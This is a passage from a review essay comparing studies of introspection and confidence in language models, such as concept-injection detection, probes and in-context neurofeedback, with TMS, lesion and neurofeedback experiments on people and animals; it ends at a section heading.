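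Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 48.5% of these prompt-only trials, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the usual test, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also mistook prompt-only trials for injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama was near chance at telling the two manipulations apart, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

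Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. However, one of their additional results suggests that Llama could to some extent tell injections from prompt manipulations. With a reworded version of the three-answer prompt, it reported an injection on 40.2% of trials with a real injection, 17.3% of prompt-only trials and 11.7% of ordinary trials. The first two rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama called real injections prompt manipulations almost as often as it identified them correctly (37.6%). The rates also varied a good deal between concepts.

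The choice of layer may have made the task harder. For each model, Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength at which it detected injections most accurately, and these layers were between 2 and 8. A concept added at layer 2 of Llama still passes through nearly all of its 80 layers, which probably process it much as they would a word in the prompt. In Gemma, they tried layers 32 and 40 but not layer 37, where the study of Gemma's gates found a detection rate of 39%.

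The wording may also have misled the models. A text that says "You can't stop thinking about" olives is an attempt to plant a thought, so "injected" is arguably a reasonable description of it when only two answers are available. Milder oddities don't seem to cause the same mistake. When Lederman and Mahowald made their two models appear to have said "Bread." for no reason, neither reported an injection unless there was one.

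*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) separates the two sources more directly by using models that can see images. The prompt says that an experimenter may inject a thought unrelated to the image. The model must then name the main object in the image, say whether a thought was injected, and name that thought. Without an injection, Gemma 3 27B named the object correctly in 147 of 150 images, so the researchers can tell when an injected concept starts to appear in what the model says it sees.

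### Disowning a planted word

In one experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, then asked the model about the word without mentioning injections. The model usually treated the word as an accident. But when he also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. This is good evidence of privileged access, because an observer who read only the text could not have predicted the difference. The mechanism could still be simple. A few attention heads might compare the word with what the earlier activations had made likely, much as the consistency heads in small models match digits. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. It peaked at an earlier layer than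 the reports of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### A null result in smaller models

Ferrara found no ability to notice changes to their own activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In the main comparison, he altered the residual stream at layer 16 while a model read a question from a standard benchmark, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The alterations had no particular meaning and included setting activations to zero, scaling them, adding noise and replacing them with reference values. Across the eight models, d′ for telling real trials from sham ones was 0.000, or chance level, over 508 pairs.

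The more precise figure, an AUROC of 0.5007, comes from a larger experiment with 11,216 pairs in only two of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. With so many pairs, Ferrara could also show that any advantage over guessing was very small, with an AUROC below 0.5015.

In the comparison across eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B denied any change on every trial. Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of the trials with an alteration and 89.5% of the sham trials. Each model gave the same answer on all or nearly all trials, so its answers could reveal little about its activations.

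Ferrara's probes, by contrast, detected the alteration at layer 16 with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. Probes on layers 20 and 24 made no errors on 48 test cases in either model, so information about the alteration was still present close to the output.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each learned to recognise the alteration from 144 labelled examples and the models had none. After Ferrara trained Qwen on 800 examples, half of them with an alteration, it correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 sham trials, with directions that had not appeared in training. The network can thus use this information in its answers, but ordinary training had not taught it to do so.

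Even without this training, Qwen's stated confidence partly reflected whether its activations had been altered. When it denied a change, its confidence averaged 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. However, Ferrara singled out this result as the largest of eight, and the lower confidence might only reflect a general disruption.

Ferrara's null result is less general than it appears, because one model's answers did depend on at least one kind of change to its activations. GLM-4 9B reported a change on 4.5% of sham trials and 6.7% of trials with the intended alteration, but on 38% of trials in which Ferrara added a random direction as a control. He interprets this as a response to disturbance in general. But he didn't test whether the random direction also made the model say yes to unrelated questions, so the higher rate could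 come from the same push towards "Yes" as in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Model size, type of alteration and prompt

These studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Alteration | Change reported when there was one | Change reported on sham trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Concept | About 20%, with the right name | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Concept | Up to 53.9% of coherent answers | 0% |
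| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | Concept | 39% | 0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Concept | 10.9% | 0% |
| Ferrara | Mistral 7B | No particular meaning | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Ferrara | GLM-4 9B | No particular meaning | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Size explains part of the disagreement. The clearest positive results come from models with at least 27 billion parameters, and Ferrara tested no model above 15 billion. But size isn't enough, since Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen shows that small models can also learn to report injections. Chat training may therefore matter as much as size, because it determines how readily a model reports that something is wrong.

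The experiments also altered activations in different ways. A concept direction resembles the activations the network produces when it reads about that concept, and features in later layers respond to it. The same may not be true of an activation set to zero or replaced with a reference value. Opus 4.1 reported random directions less often than concept directions, although GLM-4's answers show that a random direction can have a large effect in other models.

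Even two studies of concept injection in the same model can inject at very different strengths. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that concept directions in Gemma 3 27B are about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21, so the same multiplier adds a much larger vector at a later layer. This may be one reason Gemma's detection rate is 39% in one row of the table and 10.9% in another.

The prompt also has a large effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of earlier injections. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, it detected 39.9%. The study of Gemma's gates also tested seven prompts. Asking for a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B.

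Ferrara's models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, so the format alone may have hidden some of their ability to notice changes. A model's middle layers can also contain a signal of an injection that the model denies. Lederman and Mahowald applied the unembedding to these layers on trials where the model had denied an injection. The ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, and later layers then reduced it. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

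## What networks allow that experiments on people and animals do not

Lindsey could mark a model's report of an injected thought right or wrong because he had chosen the concept himself. Researchers who study confidence in people and animals ask a similar causal question, whether changing the state of a brain changes confidence, but they have much less control over what they change. Most of the experiments on people concern the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. The amount of grey matter at the front of this region correlates with how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, which suggests but doesn't show that the region produces the confidence.

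### Magnetic stimulation

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the scalp to induce electric currents in the cortex beneath it. In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness*, Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues (2010) tested whether TMS could impair people's judgement of their answers without impairing the answers. Twenty people saw a square and a diamond side by side for a fraction of a second, said which was on which side, and rated how clearly they had seen them. A program adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. The researchers gave 300 rapid pulses over 20 seconds to each side of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex. Afterwards, people identified the shapes as well as before, but their ratings separated right from wrong answers less well,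 and meta-d′ minus d′ fell by about 0.4 compared with a sham procedure.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, could not reproduce this with 90 volunteers in five groups. Their control group received real pulses to the top of the head, because prefrontal pulses can make the face twitch, which would let participants tell them from a sham. The change in meta-d′ minus d′ was 0.06 higher in the prefrontal group than in the control group, a difference toward better self-assessment but well within chance.

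The disagreement depends on whom to exclude. Bor and colleagues left out 27 people because one of the rates behind their d′ or meta-d′ was below 5% or above 95%. The z function is very steep near those limits (z is 1.64 at 95% and 2.33 at 99%), so a few ratings can largely determine a person's score. By the same standard, 13 of Rounis and colleagues' 20 participants had at least one unusable block of trials. When Bor and colleagues put the 27 people back, they found a significant difference between the groups, but it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group (0.45) than from a decline in the prefrontal group (−0.29).

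Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition*, replied with simulations. They assumed an effect as large as the original one and ran 1,000 imaginary experiments with the new design. Only 30% of these detected the effect, or 41% with the exclusions. The pattern that Bor and colleagues saw, a significant effect that disappears after exclusions, occurred in 8.9% of simulated experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, then

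P(real effect | pattern) = 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) ≈ 0.75

This is a fair reason not to read the failed replication as a refutation. But the calculation uses only whether each result was significant, not its size or direction, and it leaves out a second experiment by Bor and colleagues, which tested people individually over several days. Of the 17 participants with usable data, seven had scores that changed by at least 0.4 after prefrontal stimulation, but four of them improved and three got worse. Six of the seven also changed noticeably after stimulation of the control site, so scores based on 300 trials evidently vary a lot on their own.

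Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor and colleagues say that they never denied the prefrontal cortex a role in metacognition. They suggest that stimulation at safe levels may be too weak, or that the brain may adapt to it within seconds. *DLPFC PPC cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023) reports another failure to replicate the original result with ordinary shapes, but a different result with illusory ones. By contrast, *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* uses the same kind of stimulation and presents evidence that people's assessment of their answers about faces does depend on the lateral prefrontal cortex. The technique may be part of the problem, since *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception* reports three experiments on ambiguous images that failed to reproduce earlier effects even with more participants.

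Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev timed the pulses to coincide with the judgement in an experiment published in 2018 and covered in Shekhar's thesis, *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition* (2021). The 18 people in the analysis judged which way a striped patch was tilted and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 with the same key press. On every trial they received three pulses, 250 to 450 milliseconds after the patch appeared. Pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered average confidence by 0.09 points compared with pulses to a region that processes touch, and left accuracy unchanged.

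Pulses to the anterior prefrontal cortex, further forward, had no overall effect on confidence or on the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Shekhar then split each block of 40 trials in half and found that the ratio rose by 0.22 between the halves with anterior stimulation, while it fell slightly with stimulation elsewhere. The proposal is that the dorsolateral region reads out the strength of the evidence and the anterior region turns it into a rating. In a simple mathematical version of this,

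readout = evidence, moved towards zero by Δ

confidence signal = readout + noise

Suppose the evidence is 0.98 and the rating changes from 2 to 3 at 0.95. If stimulation sets Δ to 0.072, the value Shekhar used, the readout is 0.908. Without noise, the rating then drops from 3 to 2, but the answer stays the same because it depends on the original evidence.

The model is close to a first-order account, because confidence comes from a weakened and noisy copy of the evidence behind the answer. It reproduces the dorsolateral result naturally. To reproduce the anterior result, Shekhar had to assume that stimulation cuts the noise in the second half of a block from 0.75 to 0.10, even though the pulses were meant to disrupt the region. The difference in confidence between the two prefrontal sites was also not significant (p = 0.12), so the division of labour between them is less certain than the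 model implies.

A more recent study, *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* (Tarasi, Pasini and colleagues, 2026), targeted the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. The researchers told people before each trial how likely a target was to appear. In the first experiment, with 75 participants, people were more confident when their answer agreed with the cue and less confident when it didn't, but meta-d′ stayed between 1.01 and 1.08 whatever the cue. In the second, with 88 participants, stimulating the right parietal cortex weakened this bias. Tarasi and colleagues conclude that activity in this region affects how much expectations sway confidence, rather than how well confidence tracks accuracy.

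### Brain damage

Surgery for tumours or epilepsy sometimes removes part of the prefrontal cortex, and the change is then large and permanent. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, compared seven such patients with 11 people who had lost tissue in the temporal lobe and 19 people without brain damage. In one task, participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. In the other, they judged which of two words had been on a list they had studied. They rated their confidence after every answer. The three groups were about equally accurate and equally confident on average, but their ratios of meta-d′ to d′ differed:

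| Group | People | Dots | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 7 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 11 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No brain damage | 19 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage had lost insight into what they saw but not into what they remembered. This is evidence against a single centre that assesses every kind of answer. But it comes from seven people whose damage extended into other prefrontal areas, and nobody had measured their self-assessment before the surgery. The researchers tested them at least six months later, by which time an early problem with memory judgements could have disappeared. Judging one's perception might also be harder than judging one's memory, in which case damage to a shared mechanism would show up first in judgements of perception.

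### Training people to shift their own confidence

The human experiment most like steering is by Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*. They scanned people who were judging the direction of moving dots and trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence by the pattern of activity in frontal and parietal areas. Ten of the participants then returned for four days of training. On each trial, they tried to enlarge a disc on a screen by changing their brain activity, and a larger disc earned them more money. The researchers did not tell them that the disc's size depended on how closely their activity matched the pattern for high confidence on two of the days, and the pattern for low confidence on the other two.

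Training moved confidence in the intended direction in 16 of 20 cases without changing accuracy. Confidence can therefore change without the perceptual decision changing, much as steering changed how often Gemma abstained. If the cases were independent, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. But they were not independent, because each of the ten people was trained in both directions. Confidence was still at its new level a week after the first training, and the second training had only about 40% of the effect of the first.

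In an earlier step of the same study, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell leftward from rightward motion and used the strength of its output, in either direction, as a measure of the evidence. This measure predicted whether people were right but hardly predicted how confident they were. Cortese and colleagues infer that the brain computes confidence separately, at a later stage. This inference is uncertain because the scanner averages over many thousands of neurons at each point and could easily miss a signal that individual neurons carry.

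### Recording and silencing neurons in animals

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys seem to support the opposite view. In 2009 Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots and, on some trials, let them skip the judgement for a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys chose the certain reward more often when the motion was weak. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials without that option, so they were not just avoiding stimuli that looked hard. Neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing indicated the coming choice fired at intermediate rates when the monkey took the certain reward. The same neurons thus carried information about both the choice and the monkey's confidence in it, as a first-order account predicts.

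Silencing certain brain areas in animals can affect confidence without affecting accuracy. In 2013, Yutaka Komura and colleagues used a drug to silence part of the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain that takes part in vision. Their monkeys then opted out of a visual task more often, but categorised the stimuli as accurately as before. A year later, Armin Lak and colleagues had rats show their confidence by how long they waited for a delayed reward. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, disrupted the link between waiting and confidence but not how accurately the rats chose.

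The orbitofrontal result does not generalize straightforwardly to other animals and tasks. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) found that monkeys' judgements of their own memory depended on the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and not on the orbitofrontal cortex. The two studies differ in species, kind of judgement and how subjects expressed confidence, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

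Animal behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as a chatbot's percentages. Singh and colleagues point out that other researchers offered first-order explanations for early evidence that animals monitor their uncertainty, and that the field needed neural as well as behavioural evidence to make progress.

### The same trial with one change

An electrode records one or a few neurons, and Cortese and colleagues had to decide in advance which brain areas to examine. In a transformer, a researcher can save every activation at every layer and token. This let Kumaran and colleagues establish that the token next to the post-answer token held a readable confidence signal that had no influence on the rating. In a brain, researchers often would not have recorded the neighbouring area.

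Researchers can also specify an alteration to a network much more precisely than one to a brain. Bor and colleagues set their pulses to 80% of the strength that made a hand muscle twitch, but aimed them at a different part of the brain, which they located by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot that moved the hand. Fleming and colleagues' seven prefrontal patients had lost an average of 98 cubic centimetres of tissue (standard deviation 109). A steering vector has a known direction and length, and a researcher can add it at a single layer and token, reverse it, halve it or replace it with a random one. Networks may compensate for damage, as brains do. But Ahmad and colleagues could vary a signal in steps and measure how each later component responded, whereas the idea that a brain adapts to the pulses within seconds is still a guess.

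The greatest advantage is probably that a network can repeat a trial without being affected by the first run. People learn, tire and remember. Rounis and colleagues' participants needed less contrast in later blocks whether the magnetic stimulation was real or sham, and Shekhar's became less confident towards the end of each block wherever the coil was placed. Researchers therefore need control conditions and many participants to estimate an average effect, and they can't observe how one person would have answered on one trial without the stimulation. A network under greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same input, apart from small numerical differences. When patching changes Gemma's rating of an answer, the unpatched run shows what the rating would have been.

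Researchers can swap a network's activations between trials, but nobody can take the state of a person's cortex during a confident decision and put it into the same cortex during an unconfident one. Without these swaps, Kumaran and colleagues would have had much weaker evidence that the post-answer token carries Gemma's confidence in a particular answer.

Researchers can also change a network's training history. In a study of injection detection, they could train copies of one model on different preference data to see which ingredient produced the ability. A neurologist who first meets a patient after surgery can't go back and assess them before it.

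### Known alterations and unprompted signals

Ferrara argues that an experimenter can't set a specific, known representation in a person's brain and then ask about it, so any change has to come through the stimulus. This goes slightly too far, since TMS and neurofeedback act on the brain directly. But researchers using these methods still don't know what internal state they produced, so they can't check a person's report of it in detail.

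Neurofeedback is the closest equivalent to concept injection in people. At the end of their neurofeedback study, Cortese and colleagues asked participants whether they had trained towards high or low confidence first. Five answered correctly, four answered incorrectly and one gave no usable answer. One question per person is too few to distinguish people who notice nothing from people who notice a little. Researchers can ask a language model the question thousands of times, with different concepts and sham trials, and the model won't remember the earlier trials.

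Asking for a report can change what the brain does. Bor and colleagues describe an experiment in which each eye saw a different image, so that people's perception switched between the two. In one condition people reported the switches, and in the other the researchers inferred them from reflexive eye movements. Prefrontal activity was much lower without the reports, which suggests that some of the activity in ordinary experiments comes from preparing to report. Most work on confidence has a similar problem, because participants practise the ratings beforehand and know that one is coming. In Bor and colleagues' task and in Shekhar's, participants also gave the answer and the rating together.

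In a transformer, researchers can avoid part of this problem by reading the post-answer token, which comes before any request for a rating. With people, researchers would need deception to get something comparable, and it would work only until the first rating.

### One model, trained on human writing

The extra control comes at a price in generality. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's accuracy on 7,858 questions as 77.4%, with a standard error of

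√(0.774 × 0.226 / 7,858) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. That figure covers the uncertainty about which questions they happened to ask. It says nothing about how other models would do. One model is one subject, however many trials it runs, and a thousand copies of Gemma are still one subject. Shekhar's 18 people gave only 240 trials each for each site, but they differ from one another in the ways people do, so an average over them supports a statement about people.

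Adding models to a study helps less than adding people, because models are not independent draws from a population. Companies train them on overlapping text, and some learn from the outputs of others, such as the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. A result in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B is better than one in Gemma alone, but we can't tell from two models how common the mechanism is. Tests of injected concepts gave such different results in different networks that there is no obvious typical model to study.

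Language models may have learned to express confidence by reading about it, unlike rats, whose confidence researchers measure by how long they wait for a reward. Steyvers and Peters report that models interpret words such as "probably" much as people do on average, tend towards overconfidence like people, and are reluctant to express uncertainty. They suggest that the reluctance may come from training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer answers without uncertainty. Human-like confidence ratings are therefore poor evidence that a model assesses itself as people do. Interventions still show what the ratings depend on inside the network, however it learned to give them, but they can't show that people's ratings depend on the same thing.

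The mechanisms in people and transformers may differ because the two systems are built differently. Entropy neurons work through a normalisation step just before a transformer's output, and storing a signal at the post-answer token makes sense in a system that can look back at its earlier tokens. In people, evidence can keep arriving after a choice, which is the basis of Fleming and Daw's intermediate model, while a transformer has the whole question from the start. Shekhar's dorsolateral readout and anterior rating can be matched to Gemma's post-answer token and final colon, but the match is weak evidence of a shared design because any system that chooses first and rates afterwards needs something to carry information from one step to the other.

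Findings in people can suggest experiments on networks. Fleming and colleagues found that brain damage can affect confidence in perception without affecting confidence in memory. In a model that handles both pictures and factual questions, one could ablate a confidence signal and check whether the model's confidence ratings get worse for pictures but not for facts. Steyvers and Peters also highlight the question of whether self-assessment in models is general or specific to each domain.

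### Small networks as models of human confidence

Researchers have also built networks to explain human confidence. In 2010 Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans linked two small networks. One learned a task, and the other learned to bet high or low on whether the first one's answer was right. In one simulation, the betting network compared the first network's input with its output. The researchers reproduced the bets of a patient with blindsight, who could often respond correctly to things he said he couldn't see but failed to bet high on those answers. They also reproduced people's bets in an artificial grammar task and a card game.

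The model explains how a system can perform well and still bet badly, since the betting network needs its own training and its own usable information. It is a second-order account that can be run. However, the researchers built in the second network by hand, so the model's success shows that such an arrangement could produce the human data, but not that the brain has one.

In a 2023 study, Taylor Webb and colleagues trained a deep network to classify images and estimate the probability that each classification was right. They wanted to explain a puzzling bias in people, who give more weight to evidence for their answer than to evidence against it when judging their confidence. For example, if a faint left-tilted pattern lies over an even fainter right-tilted one, strengthening both in the right proportion makes people more confident but no more accurate. The network had the same bias, although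 nobody had designed it in. Webb and colleagues trace it to the statistics of the training images, which makes it reasonable for a system adapted to such images.

The answers and confidence of Webb and colleagues' network could diverge in this way even though both depended on the same internal variable. This makes several experiments on people harder to interpret. Cortese and colleagues' neurofeedback, for example, shifted confidence without changing accuracy, which could happen if the two depend on separate signals or if one signal is read out in two different ways. In Webb and colleagues' network, a researcher can inspect the internal variables to see which is the case.

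## What activations fail to show about self-assessment

Researchers can inspect every variable in a network, but they must still work out what each one represents. A probe that seems to detect a model's view of its own abilities may instead be detecting the wording of the prompt, a property of the text that any reader could see, or how strongly the model favors an answer, whether or not it is correct. In each case, the probe can be highly accurate without measuring self-assessment.

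### Probes that detect the wording of the prompt

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, argue that models hold six internal variables about themselves and their situation. These are awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and intentionality, meaning how strictly the model sticks to its task. They studied Llama 4 Scout and four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters.

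For each variable, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair asked the same question but had different openings. For self-assessed capability, one opening told the model that it was a mathematical expert with years of experience, and the other that it was a small model that often made mistakes. For effort, one opening asked for an immediate final answer and the other for all the reasoning. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the opening from the activation at the prompt's last token.

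Average probe accuracy at the best layer for each variable rose from 63% in the smallest model to 85% in the 14-billion-parameter model and nearly 100% in the two largest Qwen models. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the effort probe was 100% accurate at every layer, including the first.

If a probe reaches perfect accuracy after one layer, it may be detecting words in the prompt rather than a state of the model. By then, the last token has received information from earlier tokens through only one attention step, which can convey little more than the words the prompt contained. The probe could succeed just by detecting the word "immediately". The model has hardly begun to work on the question, so there is almost no processing for a variable to describe.

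Some test sets also seem to have been tiny. In the layer-by-layer results for the largest Qwen model and for Llama 4, every accuracy is a multiple of one seventh, such as 0.43, 0.71 or 0.86, which suggests seven test prompts. Llama 4's one perfect score, for perceived risk, came from a single layer. A probe guessing at random would get all seven right once in 128 tries. With 48 such probes, one per layer, at least one would do so about 31% of the time if their guesses were independent.

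To test whether their probes relied on shortcuts, Li, Bai and colleagues applied them without retraining to SimpleQA, the set of factual questions used in the abstention study. Accuracy averaged about 79% across the four Qwen models according to the paper's table, though the text gives 81%. They concluded that the probes detect general internal states.

But the new questions had the same openings, so a probe that responds to the words "mathematical expert" would pass this test. The transfer shows that the probes didn't depend on maths problems, but the main worry was that they depended on the wording of the openings. Some probes failed even with the familiar openings. The probe for perceived risk in the 30-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance.

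New wordings would be a better test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a standard probe for evaluation awareness classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as evaluations when researchers rewrote them in the format of a benchmark. A probe trained on prompts in which format and purpose varied independently misclassified 7.2% of the same requests, and it recognised every evaluation prompt in a casual format.

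*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and tests the probe on four datasets not used to build it.

These designs make it much more likely that a probe detects whether the model is being tested. But whether a prompt is a test and how expert the audience is are both facts about the prompt. A metacognitive state, as defined here, has to carry information about the system's own processing. Of the six variables, self-assessed capability comes closest to this. Researchers could test it directly by keeping the opening the same and checking whether the probe gives higher scores to the questions that the model goes on to solve.

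### Steering with the direction of an instruction

Li, Bai and colleagues also steered the models by adding or subtracting each probe's weights, scaled to a length of 1. In their most striking result, Qwen3 14B answered 44% of grade-school maths questions correctly when steered towards high self-assessed capability, and 25% when steered towards low. Those scores were seven and four correct answers out of 16. Without steering, the model got six right, so steering towards high capability added one correct answer.

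The gain didn't hold up in the other Qwen models for which the paper gives detailed figures. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the same kind of push lowered the score from 14 to 13 out of 16. The smallest model, tested on 200 questions, solved 14% with the low-capability push, 16% without steering and 17% with the high-capability push.

The results for effort are stronger. Adding the direction for "answer immediately" to the 30-billion-parameter model cut its average answer from 686 words to 491, while its score went from 13 to 14 out of 16. A separate score for answer style moved in the predicted direction in three of the five models. Audience expertise was easy to decode in the larger Qwen models, but steering it had almost no effect in four of the five models and the wrong effect in the largest. This is probably another case of information that is present but unused.

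At least the effort direction seems to influence what a model writes, as we'd expect of a direction learned from an instruction. When a prompt asks for a short answer, the network has to carry that request forward to the point where it writes the answer, so adding the direction without the words should have a similar effect. This is evidence that the model represents and follows an instruction, which it can do without monitoring itself.

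Li, Bai and colleagues also infer that the variables are independent because the weights of their six probes are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.25. But six random directions would be nearly perpendicular too. The differences between average activations were much more alike than the probe weights. A single direction accounted for 68–97% of the variation among these differences, and the researchers interpret it as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt.

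### Labels that a reader could guess

Researchers can avoid relying on prompt wording by computing labels from the model's activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of neurofeedback, the method that Cortese and colleagues used to shift people's confidence.

They started with short first-person sentences about acceptable and unacceptable acts. As a model processed each sentence, they averaged its activations at one layer over the sentence's tokens, projected the average onto a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. They then gave the model up to a few hundred labeled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one, without telling it what the labels meant.

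Some labels came from a probe trained to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. Others came from principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better when given more examples. It did best with the morality probe, and better with early principal components than with late ones. The researchers conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

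They also tested control by asking models to imitate one of the labels. They measured how far the activations moved with

d = (mean score when imitating 1 − mean score when imitating 0) / standard deviation

The model could move its activations along the morality direction when it wrote its own sentence, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes pushed them beyond their usual range. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. Li, Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

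In-context learning may be the whole explanation. If "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" has the label 1, and the same sentence with "hated" has the label 0, a person who reads a few such examples will guess the rule without knowing anything about Llama's activations. To get a 1, the person would write a kind sentence, and Llama might do the same.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the morality labels before training the probe, which gave them an arbitrary direction with no connection to morality. The new labels still depended entirely on Llama's activations, so a model that could monitor its activations might in principle have learned them, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts very long prompts.

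A linear probe was trained to predict the principal-component labels from the average of each sentence's embeddings, before any layer had processed them. This average ignores word order and nearly all context. Yet the probe predicted the labels for the first component at least as well as Llama did, and results for other components were similar.

The embedding result shows that a model doesn't need access to its own activations to predict these labels, though it doesn't show how Llama predicted them. With shuffled labels, even a model with perfect access to its activations might fail to find the direction, because an arbitrary direction in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights and the prompt supplied at most 499 labels, each either 0 or 1. The experiment therefore suggests that Llama's original success came from the meaning of the sentences, but not that Llama lacks access to its activations. Singh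 and colleagues say that a better version of the task could test for such access.

### Predicting which belief will win

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test whether models monitor their own beliefs. The prompts contradicted what a model had learned. One stated that George Auriol worked in London, when he actually worked in Paris, and then asked where he worked.

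The researchers measured how strongly the model held each answer by copying activations from its response, one at a time, into a second prompt that asks the model to talk about a placeholder. For example, if the resulting text mentioned London, that activation counted as encoding London. The dominance of a belief is the share of activations, across all layers and steps of the response, that encode it. The researchers sorted these shares into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from 30 labelled examples.

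Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B chose the right level 42–54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the question or the false statement. The probes were right 48–57% of the time, more often than the model in every comparison. This isn't a fair comparison of ability, because the probes had 450 training examples and the models had 30. But it does show that the names alone reveal much about the label, perhaps because models hold firmer beliefs about names that are common in their training text.

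In the belief study, the researchers also added a vector for the false answer to the activations. The model then predicted higher dominance for the false answer and lower dominance for the true one, which they take as preliminary evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that the prediction would shift in the same way without any monitoring if the model computes it from the names, because adding a vector for one name changes the information it uses.

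### Control without a choice of words

A model can't score well by choosing suitable words if it has to repeat a fixed sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, told four Llama and Qwen models to output a given sentence on every turn and maximise a score, without telling them how it was calculated. The score was 100 times a probe's output (for example, the probability that the sentence was positive) in one condition, 100 minus that number in a second, and random in a third. If a model can control the activations that the probe uses, the probe's output should rise in the first condition and fall in the second.

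At a middle layer, the output for sentences with neutral sentiment drifted upwards in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. The conditions differed statistically significantly for some combinations of model and dataset, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, also fixed the sentence and found an effect in three of ten models, of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale.

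These tests are much stricter than the original ones, but they are also difficult. A model sees at most 50 numbers in a single conversation and has to work out from them what raises the score, while its weights stay fixed. Cortese and colleagues' participants trained for four days, during which their brains could change. The results are evidence against current models having much control over their activations in context, but they don't show what a model could learn with further training.

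### Consistency in place of truth

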